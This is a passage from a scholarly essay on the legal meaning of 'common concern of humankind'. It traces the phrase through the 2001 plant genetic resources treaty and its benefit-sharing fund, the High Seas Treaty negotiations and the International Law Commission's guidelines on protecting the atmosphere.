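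The opposing view is that the phrase gives others a legitimate interest in conduct inside a state's borders. Kayhan argues that a common concern can lie entirely under one state's sovereignty and still affect every other state, as emissions do because the atmosphere cannot be divided along borders.

According to the survey by Sánchez Castillo (2020) in *International law and the sustainable governance of shared natural resources*, many scholars generally agree that common concern requires a balance between national sovereignty and the interests of the international community, but they disagree about where the balance lies. Werner Scholtz thinks the concept "greens" the way states exercise sovereignty over their resources. Michael Bowman goes further and sees the community's shared interests as superimposed on sovereignty, while Dinah Shelton argues that issues of common concern no longer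 fall under a state's exclusive jurisdiction. Antônio Cançado Trindade, a judge of the International Court of Justice, took the recognition of common concerns as a sign that international law had widened beyond the interests of states to include the protection of the environment and human rights.

Biodiversity is the better test of these claims. Emissions do physical harm abroad, so the older rule against damaging other states' environment already gives the affected states some ground for complaint. Suppose instead that a species of beetle lives in a single valley. Its extinction may do no measurable damage to any other country, and the older rule would then not help. Yet a party to the biodiversity convention must, as far as possible and as appropriate, protect threatened species within its own territory, and it must report on what it has done. The other parties can raise the matter at the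 conference without claiming any injury of their own. The common concern recital explains why they have this limited interest in what happens in the valley.

But they have this opening because the state agreed to the articles on conservation, reporting and review. If the valley were in a country that had never joined the convention, that country would owe no report and the conference could not review its record. A foreign government could still call the beetle's survival a common concern of humankind, but the country could answer by citing the next recital, on states' sovereign rights over their own biological resources.

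## Plant genetic resources and the spread of the phrase to other treaties

The 1992 biodiversity convention calls the conservation of biodiversity a "common concern" and leaves biological resources under national control. A 2001 treaty on crops applies the phrase to crop genetic resources themselves. The treaty replaced an older text that had called these resources a heritage of mankind, so readers can roughly compare the two labels on the same subject.

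### From heritage to concern

In 1983 the conference of the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) adopted the International Undertaking on Plant Genetic Resources. Plant genetic resources are seeds, cuttings and any other plant material whose genes may be useful to a breeder. The Undertaking called it a universally accepted principle that these resources are "a heritage of mankind" and should be available without restriction.

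Not all governments accepted it. The Undertaking was non-binding, and the United States, which had a large seed industry, stayed out. One objection was that the text covered breeders' own advanced lines as well as farmers' traditional varieties. Developing countries had the opposite complaint, that their farmers' seed went abroad without payment and came back as protected commercial varieties.

FAO's members tried to meet both complaints by reinterpreting the text. In 1989 they agreed that plant breeders' rights were compatible with the Undertaking, and that free access did not have to be free of charge. In 1991 they made the heritage of mankind subject to each state's sovereignty over its plant genetic resources. After that, "heritage" had little of the meaning it has on the deep seabed, where no state has sovereignty.

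The binding replacement, FAO's *International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture* (2001), took seven years to negotiate. In its preamble, the parties call these resources "a common concern of all countries". Unlike the 1992 preambles, this one gives a reason, which is that every country depends very largely on crop resources that originated elsewhere.

The treaty calls genetic resources a concern of "all countries", not of humankind. Cottier, in *The Principle of Common Concern of Humankind*, does not mention this difference and writes that the treaty recognises them as a common concern of humankind. "All countries" fits the stated reason better, because countries depend on one another for these resources. It also leaves out humankind, which holds rights of its own under the seabed rules.

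### How the shared pool works

Article 10 recognises that states have sovereign rights over their own crop resources and that national governments decide on access to them. The parties then agree, "in the exercise of their sovereign rights", to set up a multilateral system. Governments therefore contribute seed to a shared pool as a resource they control, rather than as common property.

The pool covers only the 35 food crops and 29 forages listed in an annex. The negotiators chose them for their importance to food security and for how much countries depend on one another for them. The list includes wheat and rice but not soybeans or groundnuts. For the listed crops, the pool includes material that governments manage themselves and that is in the public domain, along with the collections of CGIAR, a network of international agricultural research centres. The treaty only invites private collectors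 to join.

If a seed company in one member country requests a drought-tolerant wheat from a public gene bank in another, the gene bank must supply it promptly, either free or for no more than the minimal cost involved. In return, the company signs a standard material transfer agreement, a contract whose terms the treaty's members have already agreed. The company may use the seed for research, breeding and training for food and agriculture, but not to develop a drug. It may not claim intellectual property rights that limit other people's access to the seed, or to its genetic parts, "in the form received". Anyone it passes the seed to must accept the same conditions.

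If the company later sells a new variety that contains the material, it must pay into a fund if it restricts others from using the variety for further research and breeding. Otherwise, payment is voluntary. The fund is meant to benefit mainly farmers who conserve crop diversity, especially in developing countries.

A Governing Body of all the parties runs the system, normally deciding by consensus. It sets the payment rates, adopts the budget and approves procedures for dealing with non-compliance.

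In one respect, this machinery is stronger than the climate convention's. Under that convention, governments report on their emissions and adopt policies, but oil companies owe no payments. The plant treaty reaches private companies through the contracts they sign, and each party to the treaty must ensure that disputes over these contracts can be pursued under its legal system. Other parts of the treaty, such as those on conservation, finance and disputes between states, are about as weak as in the 1992 conventions.

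The arrangement also looks a good deal like common heritage. Nobody may appropriate the material as received, an international body sets the terms, and users share the benefits. These are three of the four elements in Lothian's list; the fourth is peaceful use. The 1983 Undertaking used the heritage label but had almost none of these features, which the 2001 treaty has under the softer label.

The softer label probably helped make the machinery possible, since governments that feared losing control of their seeds could accept a "concern" more easily than a "heritage". But the reassurance they needed is in article 10, which would protect their sovereignty whatever the preamble said.

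Mutual advantage seems a better explanation. Cottier argues that international law works best where states gain from one another's commitments, as they do in trade, and he lists genetic resources among the fields where this reciprocity is missing. Crops seem to be an exception, because a country that opens its sorghum collection gains access to other countries' rice collections. The common concern recital is about mutual dependence, and another recital says that states "may mutually benefit" from the system.

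Every duty in the treaty would remain without the recital, but the recital might matter in a dispute over the words "in the form received", for example if a company isolated a gene from pooled seed and patented it. Lawyers opposing the patent could cite the common concern of all countries to support a broad reading of the ban. The company's lawyers could respond by citing the articles that protect intellectual property, and such a general recital would be unlikely to settle the dispute. Specialists do not seem to rely on the recital much. Cottier remarks that a book on crop genetic resources as a global commons, edited by Michael Halewood and others, does not discuss common concern.

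### What users have paid

The Governing Body set the payment rates at its first session, in 2006. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–29 November 2025* (2025), a company can choose between two schemes:

- It can pay 0.77% of gross sales of any new product that contains pooled material and that others may not freely use for breeding. On sales of $10 million, that comes to $77,000.
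- It can pay 0.5% of gross sales on all its products of the crop concerned, whether or not they contain pooled material or carry restrictions.

The pool has worked well as a way of moving seed around the world. FAO's *Report on Implementation and Operations of the Multilateral System* (2025) lists about 2.6 million holdings available in it, more than double the figure for 2013. By August 2025, providers had reported 116,763 standard agreements, which transferred over 7 million samples to recipients in 189 countries. Nearly a tenth of the agreements were with recipients in countries that had not joined the treaty.

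The payments have been tiny by comparison. FAO's *Benefit-sharing Fund* (2025) lists everything the fund had received up to 16 May 2025:

| Source | Amount (US$) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Payments from users of the pool | 824,680 | 2.2% |
| Voluntary contributions from governments and the European Commission | 33,118,873 | 90% |
| Seed industry associations | 1,401,929 | 3.8% |
| International Fund for Agricultural Development | 1,500,000 | 4.1% |
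| Others | 7,952 | under 0.1% |
| Total | 36,853,434 | |

Users have paid about 12 cents per sample transferred, and almost 90% of that money came from one Dutch company, Nunhems. Norway and Italy together provided nearly 60% of the fund. The money has done some good, supporting 108 projects in 78 developing countries since 2009 (FAO 2025). But most of it is ordinary aid that governments could have given without a treaty on seeds.

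The low payments result partly from the system's design. Breeding a new variety takes years, so payments come long after breeders receive the seed. Many countries protect new varieties under rules that let other breeders use them, and in those cases no payment is due under the first scheme. Companies can also avoid the contract by getting their material from other sources.

### The talks on a larger pool

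In 2013 the Governing Body set up a working group to raise more money from users. Switzerland later proposed extending the pool from the listed crops to all plant genetic resources for food and agriculture, and countries negotiated the two issues as a package. Developed countries, whose breeders wanted more material, argued that a larger pool would attract more users and so bring in more money. Developing countries wanted to see the money before the pool was expanded.

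The talks broke down in 2019, after delegates had nearly agreed on a compromise that would have extended the pool while letting each country exempt a limited number of native species. When the talks resumed in 2022, a third issue, digital sequence information, had become at least as difficult. A company that can download a plant's genetic sequence may not need the seed, and so may never sign the contract required to obtain it. Developing countries wanted compulsory payments for the use of such data. Some developed countries replied that the treaty does not cover the data and that there is no agreed definition of it.

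In November 2025 the Governing Body met in Lima to settle all three issues. Most developing countries were uncomfortable with including all crops, citing national sovereignty. They also preferred a subscription system, in which users would pay regularly, while many developed countries wanted to keep the option of paying for access case by case. Regional proposals on payment rates sometimes differed by a factor of ten.

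On the last evening the chair, Alwin Kopše of Switzerland, proposed that delegates adopt a revised contract at once and leave the payment rates and the enlargement of the pool to the next session. Switzerland, Norway, the United States and several others supported this. Developing countries from Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Near East opposed it. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, they objected to the content and to receiving a complex legal text late in the day and in English only. Ramakrishnan and Fernandez Pradel (2025) wrote in *Seed Treaty*, an article for the advocacy group Third World Network, that the proposal clearly favoured developed countries. Delegates did not reach consensus and only took note of the text.

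The Governing Body normally meets every two years, so its next session is due in 2027. The officers elected for that session have been preparing it, according to FAO's *Bureau of the International Treaty meets in Rome to advance preparations*. FAO's *How the world shares its seeds* reports that governments were still debating benefit-sharing when FAO launched a study of seed exchange at the 17th UN biodiversity conference. The pool therefore remains limited to the crops listed in 2001.

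The arguments in Lima were about sovereignty, money and trust. All the countries there had accepted that crop resources are their common concern, but that did not settle how large the pool should be or what a seed company should pay.

### The phrase in other treaties

Lists of common concern treaties are often longer than the treaties' wording justifies. The International Law Commission's *Protection of the atmosphere* (2021) cites the conventions on biodiversity, desertification and mercury as using "this expression or similar language". But the desertification convention of 1994 refers to the concern of the "international community", and the Minamata Convention of 2013 describes mercury as a chemical "of global concern" because it travels long distances through the air.

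The UNESCO convention of 2003 on intangible cultural heritage, such as traditional music and crafts, comes a little closer. Its parties refer to a "common concern" to safeguard "the intangible cultural heritage of humanity", which combines the vocabularies of common concern and common heritage. "Common concern" here expresses the parties' motive for making the treaty. Cottier, who would like common concern to become a binding principle, finds no normative dimension in this use of the phrase.

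The full phrase appears in a regional treaty, the revised African Convention on the Conservation of Nature and Natural Resources, adopted in Maputo in 2003. The parties affirm that conserving the global environment is a common concern of humankind as a whole. They add that conserving the African environment is a primary concern of all Africans, which avoids suggesting that outsiders have an equal say.

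Two sets of expert texts go further and put the phrase in their main provisions. The International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, adopted the New Delhi Declaration of Principles of International Law Relating to Sustainable Development in 2002. Its first principle is the duty of states to ensure the sustainable use of natural resources. There the declaration calls the protection of the natural environment the common concern of humankind, and the resources of outer space and the deep seabed the common heritage of humankind.

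The other text is the Draft International Covenant on Environment and Development, which lawyers working with the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) first published in 1995 and have revised several times. Article 3 makes the global environment "a common concern of humanity". In their commentary, the drafters conclude that the global environment can no longer be solely a matter of each state's domestic jurisdiction. IUCN offered the covenant as a model for a treaty, but states have never adopted it.

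| Text | Words | Object | Whose concern | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desertification convention, 1994 | "urgent concern of the international community" | The harm done by desertification and drought | The international community | Preamble |
| Plant treaty, 2001 | "a common concern of all countries" | Crop genetic resources | All countries | Preamble |
| Intangible heritage convention, 2003 | "the universal will and the common concern" | Safeguarding intangible cultural heritage | Not stated | Preamble |
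| Revised African nature convention, 2003 | Common concern of humankind as a whole | Conservation of the global environment | Humankind | Preamble |
| Mercury convention, 2013 | "a chemical of global concern" | Mercury | Not stated | Preamble |
| IUCN draft covenant, 1995 (non-binding) | "a common concern of humanity" | The global environment | Humanity | Article 3 |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2002 (non-binding) | "the common concern of humankind" | Protection of the natural environment | Humankind | Principle 1 |

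All five treaties in the table use their version of the phrase in the preamble, while both non-binding texts use it in an article or principle. Governments have not been willing to treat common concern as a rule they would have to follow, although lawyers drafting independently have been willing to treat it as a rule.

Two recent negotiations have not added to the list of treaties that use the phrase. The World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 without it. The preamble calls unequal development in the control of disease a "common danger", a term from the WHO's constitution. The agreement nevertheless provides for a pool rather like the one for crops. Laboratories share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and participating manufacturers set aside part of their vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic. An annex is to set out the details.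 The UN resolution that opened talks on a plastics treaty in 2022 describes plastic pollution as a serious environmental problem "at a global scale". A session in Geneva in August 2025 ended without an agreed treaty.

### Whether repetition adds weight

Kayhan takes the General Assembly's repeated use of common concern in its climate resolutions as a sign that states generally accept the concept. This repetition may well make it harder for a government to claim that climate change or species loss is of no concern to other states. But customary law also requires a general practice, and it is hard to say what that practice would be. Parties to the plant treaty share seeds under a standard contract, while parties to the mercury convention restrict mercury, and both groups are carrying out the articles of the treaty they joined.

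The looser versions of the phrase do not make its meaning clearer, because "concern" means different things in different treaties. It refers to a hazard in the mercury convention and to a motive in the heritage convention, while in the plant treaty it follows from countries' dependence on one another. Turkey's official translators used words meaning "problem" and "worry" for the 1992 conventions, but chose one meaning "interest" for the plant treaty. Kayhan considers that word too weak to convey the seriousness of "concern".

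A small change of wording in Lima suggests that the phrase "common concern" has gained little legal force. A draft resolution on crop diversity mentioned the "shared responsibility" of conserving it. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that delegates changed this to "shared interest" after consultations between the United States and Paraguay. Negotiators in the 1990 biodiversity talks had also dropped "responsibility" for a weaker word.

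## The negotiation over biodiversity on the high seas

In both the biodiversity convention and the plant treaty, "concern" replaced "heritage". Supporters of common concern proposed it again in the talks on life in the high seas, to resolve another dispute over heritage. But the negotiators kept "heritage" and left out "concern" in the resulting 2023 agreement on marine biological diversity in areas beyond national jurisdiction, commonly called the High Seas Treaty. The agreement applies to about 64% of the ocean's surface.

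### A microbe between two regimes

The Law of the Sea Convention allows free use of the high seas but treats the minerals of the Area, the seabed underneath, as common heritage. The convention does not mention marine genetic resources, meaning material from marine plants, animals and microbes whose genes may be useful, because the subject was barely known when states negotiated it. So it was unclear which rules applied to a microbe living on a deep-sea vent. The Nereus Program's *Step forward in protecting the high seas despite competing interests* gives the example of a company developing a cancer drug from a deep-sea organism. Many developing countries wanted a share of the benefits from such a drug.

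According to Lothian, the United States, Japan and Russia argued most forcefully for the freedom of the seas, and Iceland and South Korea also held that the seabed regime covers only minerals. They relied on article 133 of the convention, which defines the "resources" of the Area as mineral resources. In their view, the high seas rules apply wherever the convention does not provide otherwise, so anyone may collect a sponge or a microbe. Their own companies and ships were the most likely to collect them.

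The Group of 77 and China, a bloc that speaks for most developing countries, wanted the common heritage principle to apply. At the third session of the treaty conference, in August 2019, the State of Palestine, speaking for the bloc, called it the "bedrock principle" for protecting this biodiversity. The bloc relied on article 136, which makes both the Area and its resources common heritage. It argued that the seabed, in the ordinary meaning of the word, includes what lives there, and that the convention regulates resources by the zone in which they are found. Jamaica went further and argued that common heritage was already customary law, which is doubtful. *International Treaty Negotiations and the Status of the Principle* (2023), an article in the *Harvard International Law Journal*, calls its customary status controversial and traces the dispute to the opposing interests of industrialised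 and developing states.

The freedom camp had the better textual argument about the word "resources". But article 133 only keeps living things out of the mining rules, and does not say that the freedom of the high seas governs them instead. The developing countries' argument from zones worked only for the seabed. If the zone determines the rules, a microbe that drifts up into the water becomes free for anyone to take. *Marine genetic resources in areas beyond national jurisdiction*, from the International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED), tries to avoid this by treating the whole ocean beyond national jurisdiction as a single ecosystem under common heritage. That may be good ecology, but it would require states to replace the convention's separate rules for the seabed and the water rather than interpret them.

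De Lucia compares the dispute to the earlier one over seabed minerals. Seo Jin-woong (2022) notes that developing countries rejected common heritage in the biodiversity talks of 1990. He takes their change of position as a sign that states never accepted common heritage as a general principle, and warns that without an agreed definition it is only a policy slogan.

By July 2017 a preparatory committee had sorted the possible contents of a treaty into points most delegations agreed on and points they did not. According to IDDRI, a French policy institute, the points without agreement included common heritage and the freedom of the high seas.

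### Common concern as a middle ground

IUCN proposed using common concern during the committee's work in 2016. Chelsea Bowling, Elizabeth Pierson and Stephanie Ratté argued for it the same year in *The Common Concern of Humankind*, a paper on the UN's website for the talks. They thought the phrase would link the new treaty to the biodiversity convention and to efforts on climate change, and give ocean protection a strong foundation.

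Lothian developed the idea into a compromise on genetic resources. If states declared the conservation and sustainable use of high seas biodiversity a common concern, the international community would gain a legitimate interest in that biodiversity, including its genetic resources, and a shared responsibility to help protect it. No one would have to decide whether the resources were common property or free for the taking. Lothian thought the community's interest would still justify rules on access and benefit-sharing. She wanted the phrase "common concern" in the preamble and the operative provisions.

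She also described how sharing might work. Researchers and companies would put their samples and raw data into open collections, which would help countries that could not afford deep-sea expeditions. Because companies regard such data as commercially sensitive, they could keep it private for a reasonable period while they published results or applied for patents. IUCN similarly wanted benefit-sharing to support marine research.

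The proposal would have applied the same principle to biodiversity on both sides of the line where national waters end, and it would have given states with no interest in drug development a stated interest in the survival of high seas species. Lothian also hoped that the phrase would remind delegates what the treaty was for. She feared a "gold fever" over resources that had so far produced very little commercial development.

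But common concern could not settle who should be paid. Japan could have accepted the phrase and argued that open data satisfied everyone's legitimate interest, while Jamaica could have argued that the same phrase entitled developing countries to a percentage of sales. Both readings are plausible because the phrase was meant to leave out ownership, which the two camps were arguing about. The useful part of Lothian's compromise is the open collections with a period of privacy, which states could have adopted under any principle, or without agreeing on one.

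Her own evidence suggests that a compromise needed to offer benefits, and that another principle would not have been a substitute. Several developing countries had signalled that they might move away from common heritage in return for "tangible gains" from a practical sharing arrangement.

Governments do not seem to have fought over common concern. The committee chair's papers of 2017 and a negotiating aid of December 2018 mentioned it, but the revised draft of November 2019 did not. Lothian reports little discussion of the concept and names no government that championed it.

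### How heritage came back

The draft of 17 May 2019 left out common heritage. At the August session the Group of 77 and China asked for it to be included, and Myanmar, Paraguay, the Philippines, Thailand and Malawi supported this in their own statements. The November draft listed "the principle of the common heritage of mankind" among its general principles, although the word "principles" in the heading was still in square brackets, which mark wording that delegates have not agreed on.

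Three years later, negotiators were still divided over whether common heritage was a principle of international law or merely a concept. *China in the UNCLOS and BBNJ Negotiations* describes a lengthy debate on the question in New York in August 2022. The talks ended on 4 March 2023, and states formally adopted the agreement that June. Carbon Brief's *What does the 'High Seas Treaty' mean for climate change and biodiversity?* notes that the final text includes both the common heritage principle and the freedom of the high seas. The treaty's popular name was also contentious, because some observers thought that "high seas" favoured the freedom camp.

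Article 7 lists the principles and approaches that "shall" guide the parties. They include the principle of the "common heritage of humankind which is set out in the Convention" (paragraph (b)) and "the freedom of marine scientific research, together with other freedoms of the high seas" (paragraph (c)). The article does not rank them.

The last words of paragraph (b) allow each side to claim that it conceded nothing. A government that favours freedom of the high seas can say that the Law of the Sea Convention sets out common heritage only for the seabed and its minerals, so the paragraph adds nothing for living things. A developing country can reply that the 2023 agreement is about living things, so including a principle that does not apply to them would be pointless. Still, common heritage appears here in an operative provision, and none of the treaties discussed so far includes common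 concern in one.

The preamble does not mention common concern either. Its closest passages refer to the "interests and needs of humankind as a whole" (UK Government, *Agreement under UN Convention on Law of the Sea*, 2023) and to the parties' desire to act as stewards of the ocean for present and future generations. The first passage comes almost word for word from the preamble of the 1982 convention, so it is not a reworded version of the IUCN proposal.

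Li and Xing (2024), in *A critical appraisal of the BBNJ agreement*, regret the omission. They want states to recognise the decline of the high seas as a common concern, to stress shared obligations and encourage cooperation. Their proposal is narrower than Lothian's because it covers the damage but not the use of the resources. It would probably have been easier for both camps to accept, but it would have done even less to settle the argument about money.

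### What a collector owes

The rules on genetic resources combine both principles. Under article 11, any party, and any person or company under its jurisdiction, may collect these resources, as supporters of high-seas freedom wanted. But no state may claim sovereignty over them, all activities must be for peaceful purposes, and the article describes those activities as being for the benefit of all humanity. Most elements of common heritage are therefore present. International management is the weakest, because collectors must give notice but do not need permission.

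Suppose that a university in a member country sends a ship to collect sponges from the deep seabed:

- Six months before the voyage, or as early as possible, its government must notify the treaty's clearing-house, a shared information platform. The clearing-house gives the collection an identifier that stays with the samples and data.
- Within a year of collection, the clearing-house must receive details of where the samples and the genetic sequences are kept.
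- If someone then works on the material, it must go into a publicly accessible collection or database within three years of the start of that work, or as soon as it becomes available.
- If the work leads to a patent or a product, the clearing-house must be told, with information on sales where that is available.

This is close to the open system that Lothian and IUCN recommended, and the negotiators reached it without using their phrase.

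Article 14 of the agreement also requires developed countries that join to make an annual payment to a special fund, equal to half of their assessed contribution to the treaty's budget. A country assessed at $1 million would therefore pay another $500,000. The amount does not depend on whether anyone in that country has collected a sponge or sold a drug, so developing countries get some income without waiting for products that may never appear. However, the initial money comes from governments, and companies may never contribute. The crop pool also came to depend largely on government money, although its designers had meant users to provide it.

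The conference of the parties can later replace this payment with another system. The options include payments at set stages of development, a percentage of sales, and a periodic fee based on how active each country is. If the parties cannot reach consensus, a three-quarters majority can decide, and a party may then delay applying the new system to itself for up to four years. A 15-member committee on access and benefit-sharing will make recommendations.

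Other bodies will deal with science, finance, capacity-building and compliance. The conference can create marine protected areas by a three-quarters vote if consensus fails, although a party may opt out on limited grounds. The 1992 climate and biodiversity conventions, whose preambles both refer to a common concern of humankind, contain no comparable power.

### Entry into force

The agreement opened for signature on 20 September 2023 and reached the required 60 ratifications on 19 September 2025, according to the High Seas Alliance's *High Seas Treaty Ratification Tracker*. It entered into force on 17 January 2026. By 23 September 2026 it had 100 parties, after Germany, Canada, Australia and three other countries joined during the UN General Assembly (High Seas Alliance, *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties*, 2026).

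The conference of the parties is due to hold its first session in January 2027, and its priority will be institutions and operating rules. How the rules on genetic resources will work is therefore still largely unknown. Rometius and Wang (2025), in *Unlocking the global commons*, point to the uncertain model for sharing benefits and the unclear treatment of "derivatives". These include compounds that an organism produces, as opposed to its genes, and a drug company may well be interested only in the compound.

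### Why the softer term did not win

Whether a country wanted common heritage seems to have depended on who already controlled the resource. In 1990 Malaysia and Brazil controlled their own forests, and a heritage rule might have given outsiders a claim to what grew in them. No state has sovereignty over the high seas, so a developing country without research ships had nothing to lose from common heritage there and might gain a share of the proceeds. Under freedom of the high seas, it would receive only what those who collected the resources chose to give. Common concern does not change who owns a resource, which on the high seas would have suited the countries that could get there first.

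Article 7 lists common heritage in paragraph (b) and the freedom it was supposed to replace in paragraph (c), and the duties to notify, deposit and pay would survive if paragraph (b) were deleted, so heritage did not win outright. The principle may have helped developing countries obtain those duties, but the drafting history does not show how much was due to the principle and how much to the bloc's numbers and persistence. The principle is more likely to have a legal effect when the parties choose a permanent payment system. Developing countries can then cite paragraph (b) to support a percentage of sales, and the countries whose companies would have to pay it can cite paragraph (c).

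## The International Law Commission's guidelines on the atmosphere

While governments were arguing about the high seas, the International Law Commission spent eight years on guidelines for protecting the atmosphere. Its members argued, among other things, about whether to include the words "common concern of humankind" and what the Commission would have to say about them if it did.

The UN General Assembly elects the Commission's 34 members, who sit as individual experts and not as delegates of their governments. They write down the rules that states already follow and propose new ones where the law is undeveloped. For each topic, one member acts as Special Rapporteur and proposes texts, which a drafting committee revises. The Commission adopts a draft on first reading, governments comment on it, and the Commission adopts a final version on second reading. The final texts are not binding,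 but courts and governments often cite them.

### The 2013 understanding

Shinya Murase, a Japanese member of the International Law Commission, proposed the topic. In his proposal, which the Commission annexed to its 2011 report, he argued that existing treaties on the atmosphere left substantial gaps in the regions, activities and substances they covered, and above all in the applicable principles. He planned a set of draft articles that could become a framework convention comparable to the Law of the Sea Convention.

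*First report on the protection of the atmosphere* (Murase, 2014) recorded several governments' objections to the Commission's work on the atmosphere. The United States thought that the treaties were working relatively well and that the law should not be codified during negotiations. France found the subject too technical. By 2012 Britain, China, Russia and the Netherlands had made similar remarks, so all five permanent members of the Security Council had expressed doubts.

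The Commission took up the topic in August 2013, but only on conditions, which its members call the 2013 understanding:

- The work would not interfere with political negotiations, including those on climate change, the ozone layer and long-range air pollution.
- It would not deal with liability, the polluter-pays principle, the precautionary principle, common but differentiated responsibilities, or transfers of money and technology to developing countries.
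- It would not deal with particular substances under negotiation, such as black carbon, or try to fill gaps in the treaties.
- It would produce guidelines, and these would not seek to impose on existing treaty regimes any rules or principles that those regimes did not already contain.

The proposal had been intended to fill gaps. Common concern was not among the excluded subjects, and the last condition arguably allowed it, at least for climate change, because the climate convention already contained the phrase. But the Commission had excluded common but differentiated responsibilities, so the guidelines could not settle who should do most to protect the atmosphere, whatever they called it.

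Murase read the conditions narrowly. He wrote that he would not fill the gaps but would certainly identify them, and that nothing in the understanding stopped him from discussing customary law.

### Murase's first proposal

In his 2014 report Murase arrived at common concern by ruling out the alternatives. Each state has complete sovereignty over its airspace, but airspace is a fixed zone above a territory, whereas the air itself moves through it and across borders. For the same reason he rejected common property, the status of the high seas and the airspace above them, since that too is a status for places. Common heritage would have required an institution to allocate rights and benefits, which governments widely considered premature. (He also repeated the usual account of Malta's failed heritage proposal.)

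Murase settled on common concern in his draft guideline 3, headed "Legal Status of the Atmosphere". It described the atmosphere as a natural resource essential for life on earth and concluded that "its protection is a common concern of humankind". He expected that states would no longer be able to claim that atmospheric problems were their own domestic business. He also argued that the concept would "certainly lead to the creation of substantive legal obligations" for all states, and that these would be enforceable *erga omnes*. In support he cited the *Barcelona Traction* judgment, which refers to "the concern of all States".

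Murase then partly qualified this. He thought it might be too early to read common concern as giving every state standing to enforce the rules, because no suitable procedure existed. He also thought it might be premature to derive rights for individuals or future generations from it. It is hard to see how a duty can be owed to every state if most states have no standing to enforce it. Murase may have meant that the duty existed in principle and that only a court to hear the claim was missing. Even so, the report does not show how a statement of concern becomes a duty, a step also missing from Kirgis's argument about the 1988 resolution.

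### How "pressing concern" replaced it

In 2015, Murase again proposed common concern in draft guideline 3 of his second report, but the concern was now the degradation of the atmosphere rather than its protection. One member wanted to restore "protection", according to the International Law Commission's *Summary records of the first part of the sixty-seventh session*.

The more serious objections were about the legal consequences the term might have. One member told the International Law Commission that it should establish the implications of common concern before recognising it as a principle. He was somewhat reassured that Murase's new report excluded some academics' expansive readings, but he was still not convinced about the form. Another speaker said that common concern was a concept and not a legal principle, and that it generated no *erga omnes* obligation. He was willing to have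 the guidelines state this, or to mention common concern in the preamble, as Georg Nolte, the German member, had suggested.

The supporters were not asking for much more than this. One member who would have preferred common heritage came to accept common concern because it created no specific substantive obligations. By May 2015 there was a fair amount of agreement that the phrase did very little, but the sceptics worried that somebody would later read more into it.

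Some members also argued that the international community had "abandoned" the expression "common concern of humankind" after 1992, according to the International Law Commission's *Provisional summary record of the 3508th meeting* (2021). This was already wrong, because the revised African nature convention of 2003 uses the full phrase. Governments then put it into the Paris Agreement in December 2015, seven months after the debate.

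By then the Commission had already compromised by sending draft guideline 3 to the drafting committee for use in a possible preamble. There it described the protection of the atmosphere as "a pressing concern of the international community as a whole", and this wording survived the first reading in 2018. In its commentary to that draft, the Commission conceded that treaties and scholarship gave common concern some support, but explained that its legal consequences "remain unclear". It wanted to make a factual statement about the gravity of the problem, not a normative one. It had borrowed "pressing concern" from its own criteria for choosing new topics.

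The borrowed phrase "the international community as a whole" was an odd choice for members who were nervous about *erga omnes* duties, because it is the standard term for the body to which states owe them. The Commission had used it that way in its articles on state responsibility. Nobody seems to have drawn a legal conclusion from its use in the guidelines, which suggests that the members were worried less by the literal meaning of "common concern of humankind" than by the claims scholars had already attached to it.

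### What governments asked for

The International Law Commission sent the 2018 draft to governments and had received 14 written replies by January 2020, including one from Finland on behalf of the five Nordic countries. It published the replies together.

Four of the replies, speaking for eight countries, clearly asked for "common concern of humankind":

- Antigua and Barbuda preferred it because it was the wording of the climate convention and the Paris Agreement.
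- The Nordic countries called the omission disappointing. If the legal implications were unclear, they suggested, the Commission could use its commentary to help clarify them.
- The Netherlands found the fear of legal consequences from a preamble unconvincing, and thought that a new expression only created confusion.
- Portugal wanted the phrase because it was normative. For the progressive development of the law, it argued, a normative statement was better than a factual one.

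Portugal and the Netherlands therefore asked for the same words for nearly opposite reasons. The Netherlands thought the wording was safe, while Portugal hoped it would have some effect.

Two other governments leaned the same way. Germany welcomed the urgency of "pressing concern" but thought "common concern" might be justified, and Japan asked the Commission to reconsider the paragraph in view of the Paris Agreement. Estonia used "pressing concern" without objection and only wanted it moved further down the preamble. The other written replies, including those of Britain and the United States, did not discuss the choice of term.

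Murase's *Sixth report on the protection of the atmosphere* (2020) set out his recommended changes for the second reading. When he introduced the report in April 2021, he told the Commission that every state that had addressed the matter preferred "common concern" and that none favoured "pressing concern". His count also drew on statements by 41 states in the General Assembly's legal committee in 2018. The written replies support his claim that no state favoured "pressing concern". His claim about "common concern" slightly overstates support from Germany and Japan, and it leaves out how many governments gave no written view. Even so, "pressing concern" was in a weak position as a compromise because no government defended it.

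The Paris Agreement probably strengthened the case for the phrase more than the number of requests did. Germany and Japan both relied on it, and it refuted the argument that states had abandoned the expression. It did not resolve the objection that the phrase's consequences were unclear, because there too governments had put the words in the preamble without explaining them.

### The argument in April 2021

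Michael Wood, the British member, made the most detailed case against restoring the phrase. He accused Murase of reading the governments' comments selectively and of reopening nearly every compromise of the first reading. He also disputed the history, saying the Commission had rejected "common concern" to avoid unintended legal consequences, not because states had stopped using it. The 2018 commentary supports his account, since the only reason it gives is that the consequences were unclear.

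Wood reminded his colleagues that UNEP's group of legal experts had found in 1990 and 1991 that the concept of common concern of humankind still had "no legal consequences in terms of rights and duties". He added that others sometimes seemed to think differently, and mentioned recent academic initiatives. Earlier in his speech, he had wondered whether Murase hoped the guidelines could serve in legal strategies before courts. If the phrase was nevertheless restored, Wood said, the commentary would have to state very clearly that it had no legal implications and was only another way of saying "pressing concern".

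Claudio Grossman Guiloff, the Chilean member, supported Murase. He argued that it would be inconsistent to treat climate change as a common concern but not the protection of the atmosphere, since climate change, pollution and degradation were inextricably linked. He also wanted the Commission to recognise the duty to protect the atmosphere as an *erga omnes* obligation, one owed to everyone. He credited the Paris Agreement with articulating that obligation, which overstates the agreement, since it does not mention *erga omnes* obligations. Still, Wood's worry had some basis, because a member of the Commission was asking for both the phrase and the *erga omnes* duty in the same speech, even if he did not derive one from the other.

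The members compromised by adopting Murase's wording and most of Wood's disclaimer. The table shows how the wording developed from start to finish.

| Draft | What the concern is | Words | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murase, 2014 | Protection of the atmosphere | "a common concern of humankind" | Guideline 3, on legal status |
| Murase, 2015 | Degradation of atmospheric conditions | The same | Guideline 3 |
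| First reading, 2018 | Protection of the atmosphere from pollution and degradation | "a pressing concern of the international community as a whole" | Preamble |
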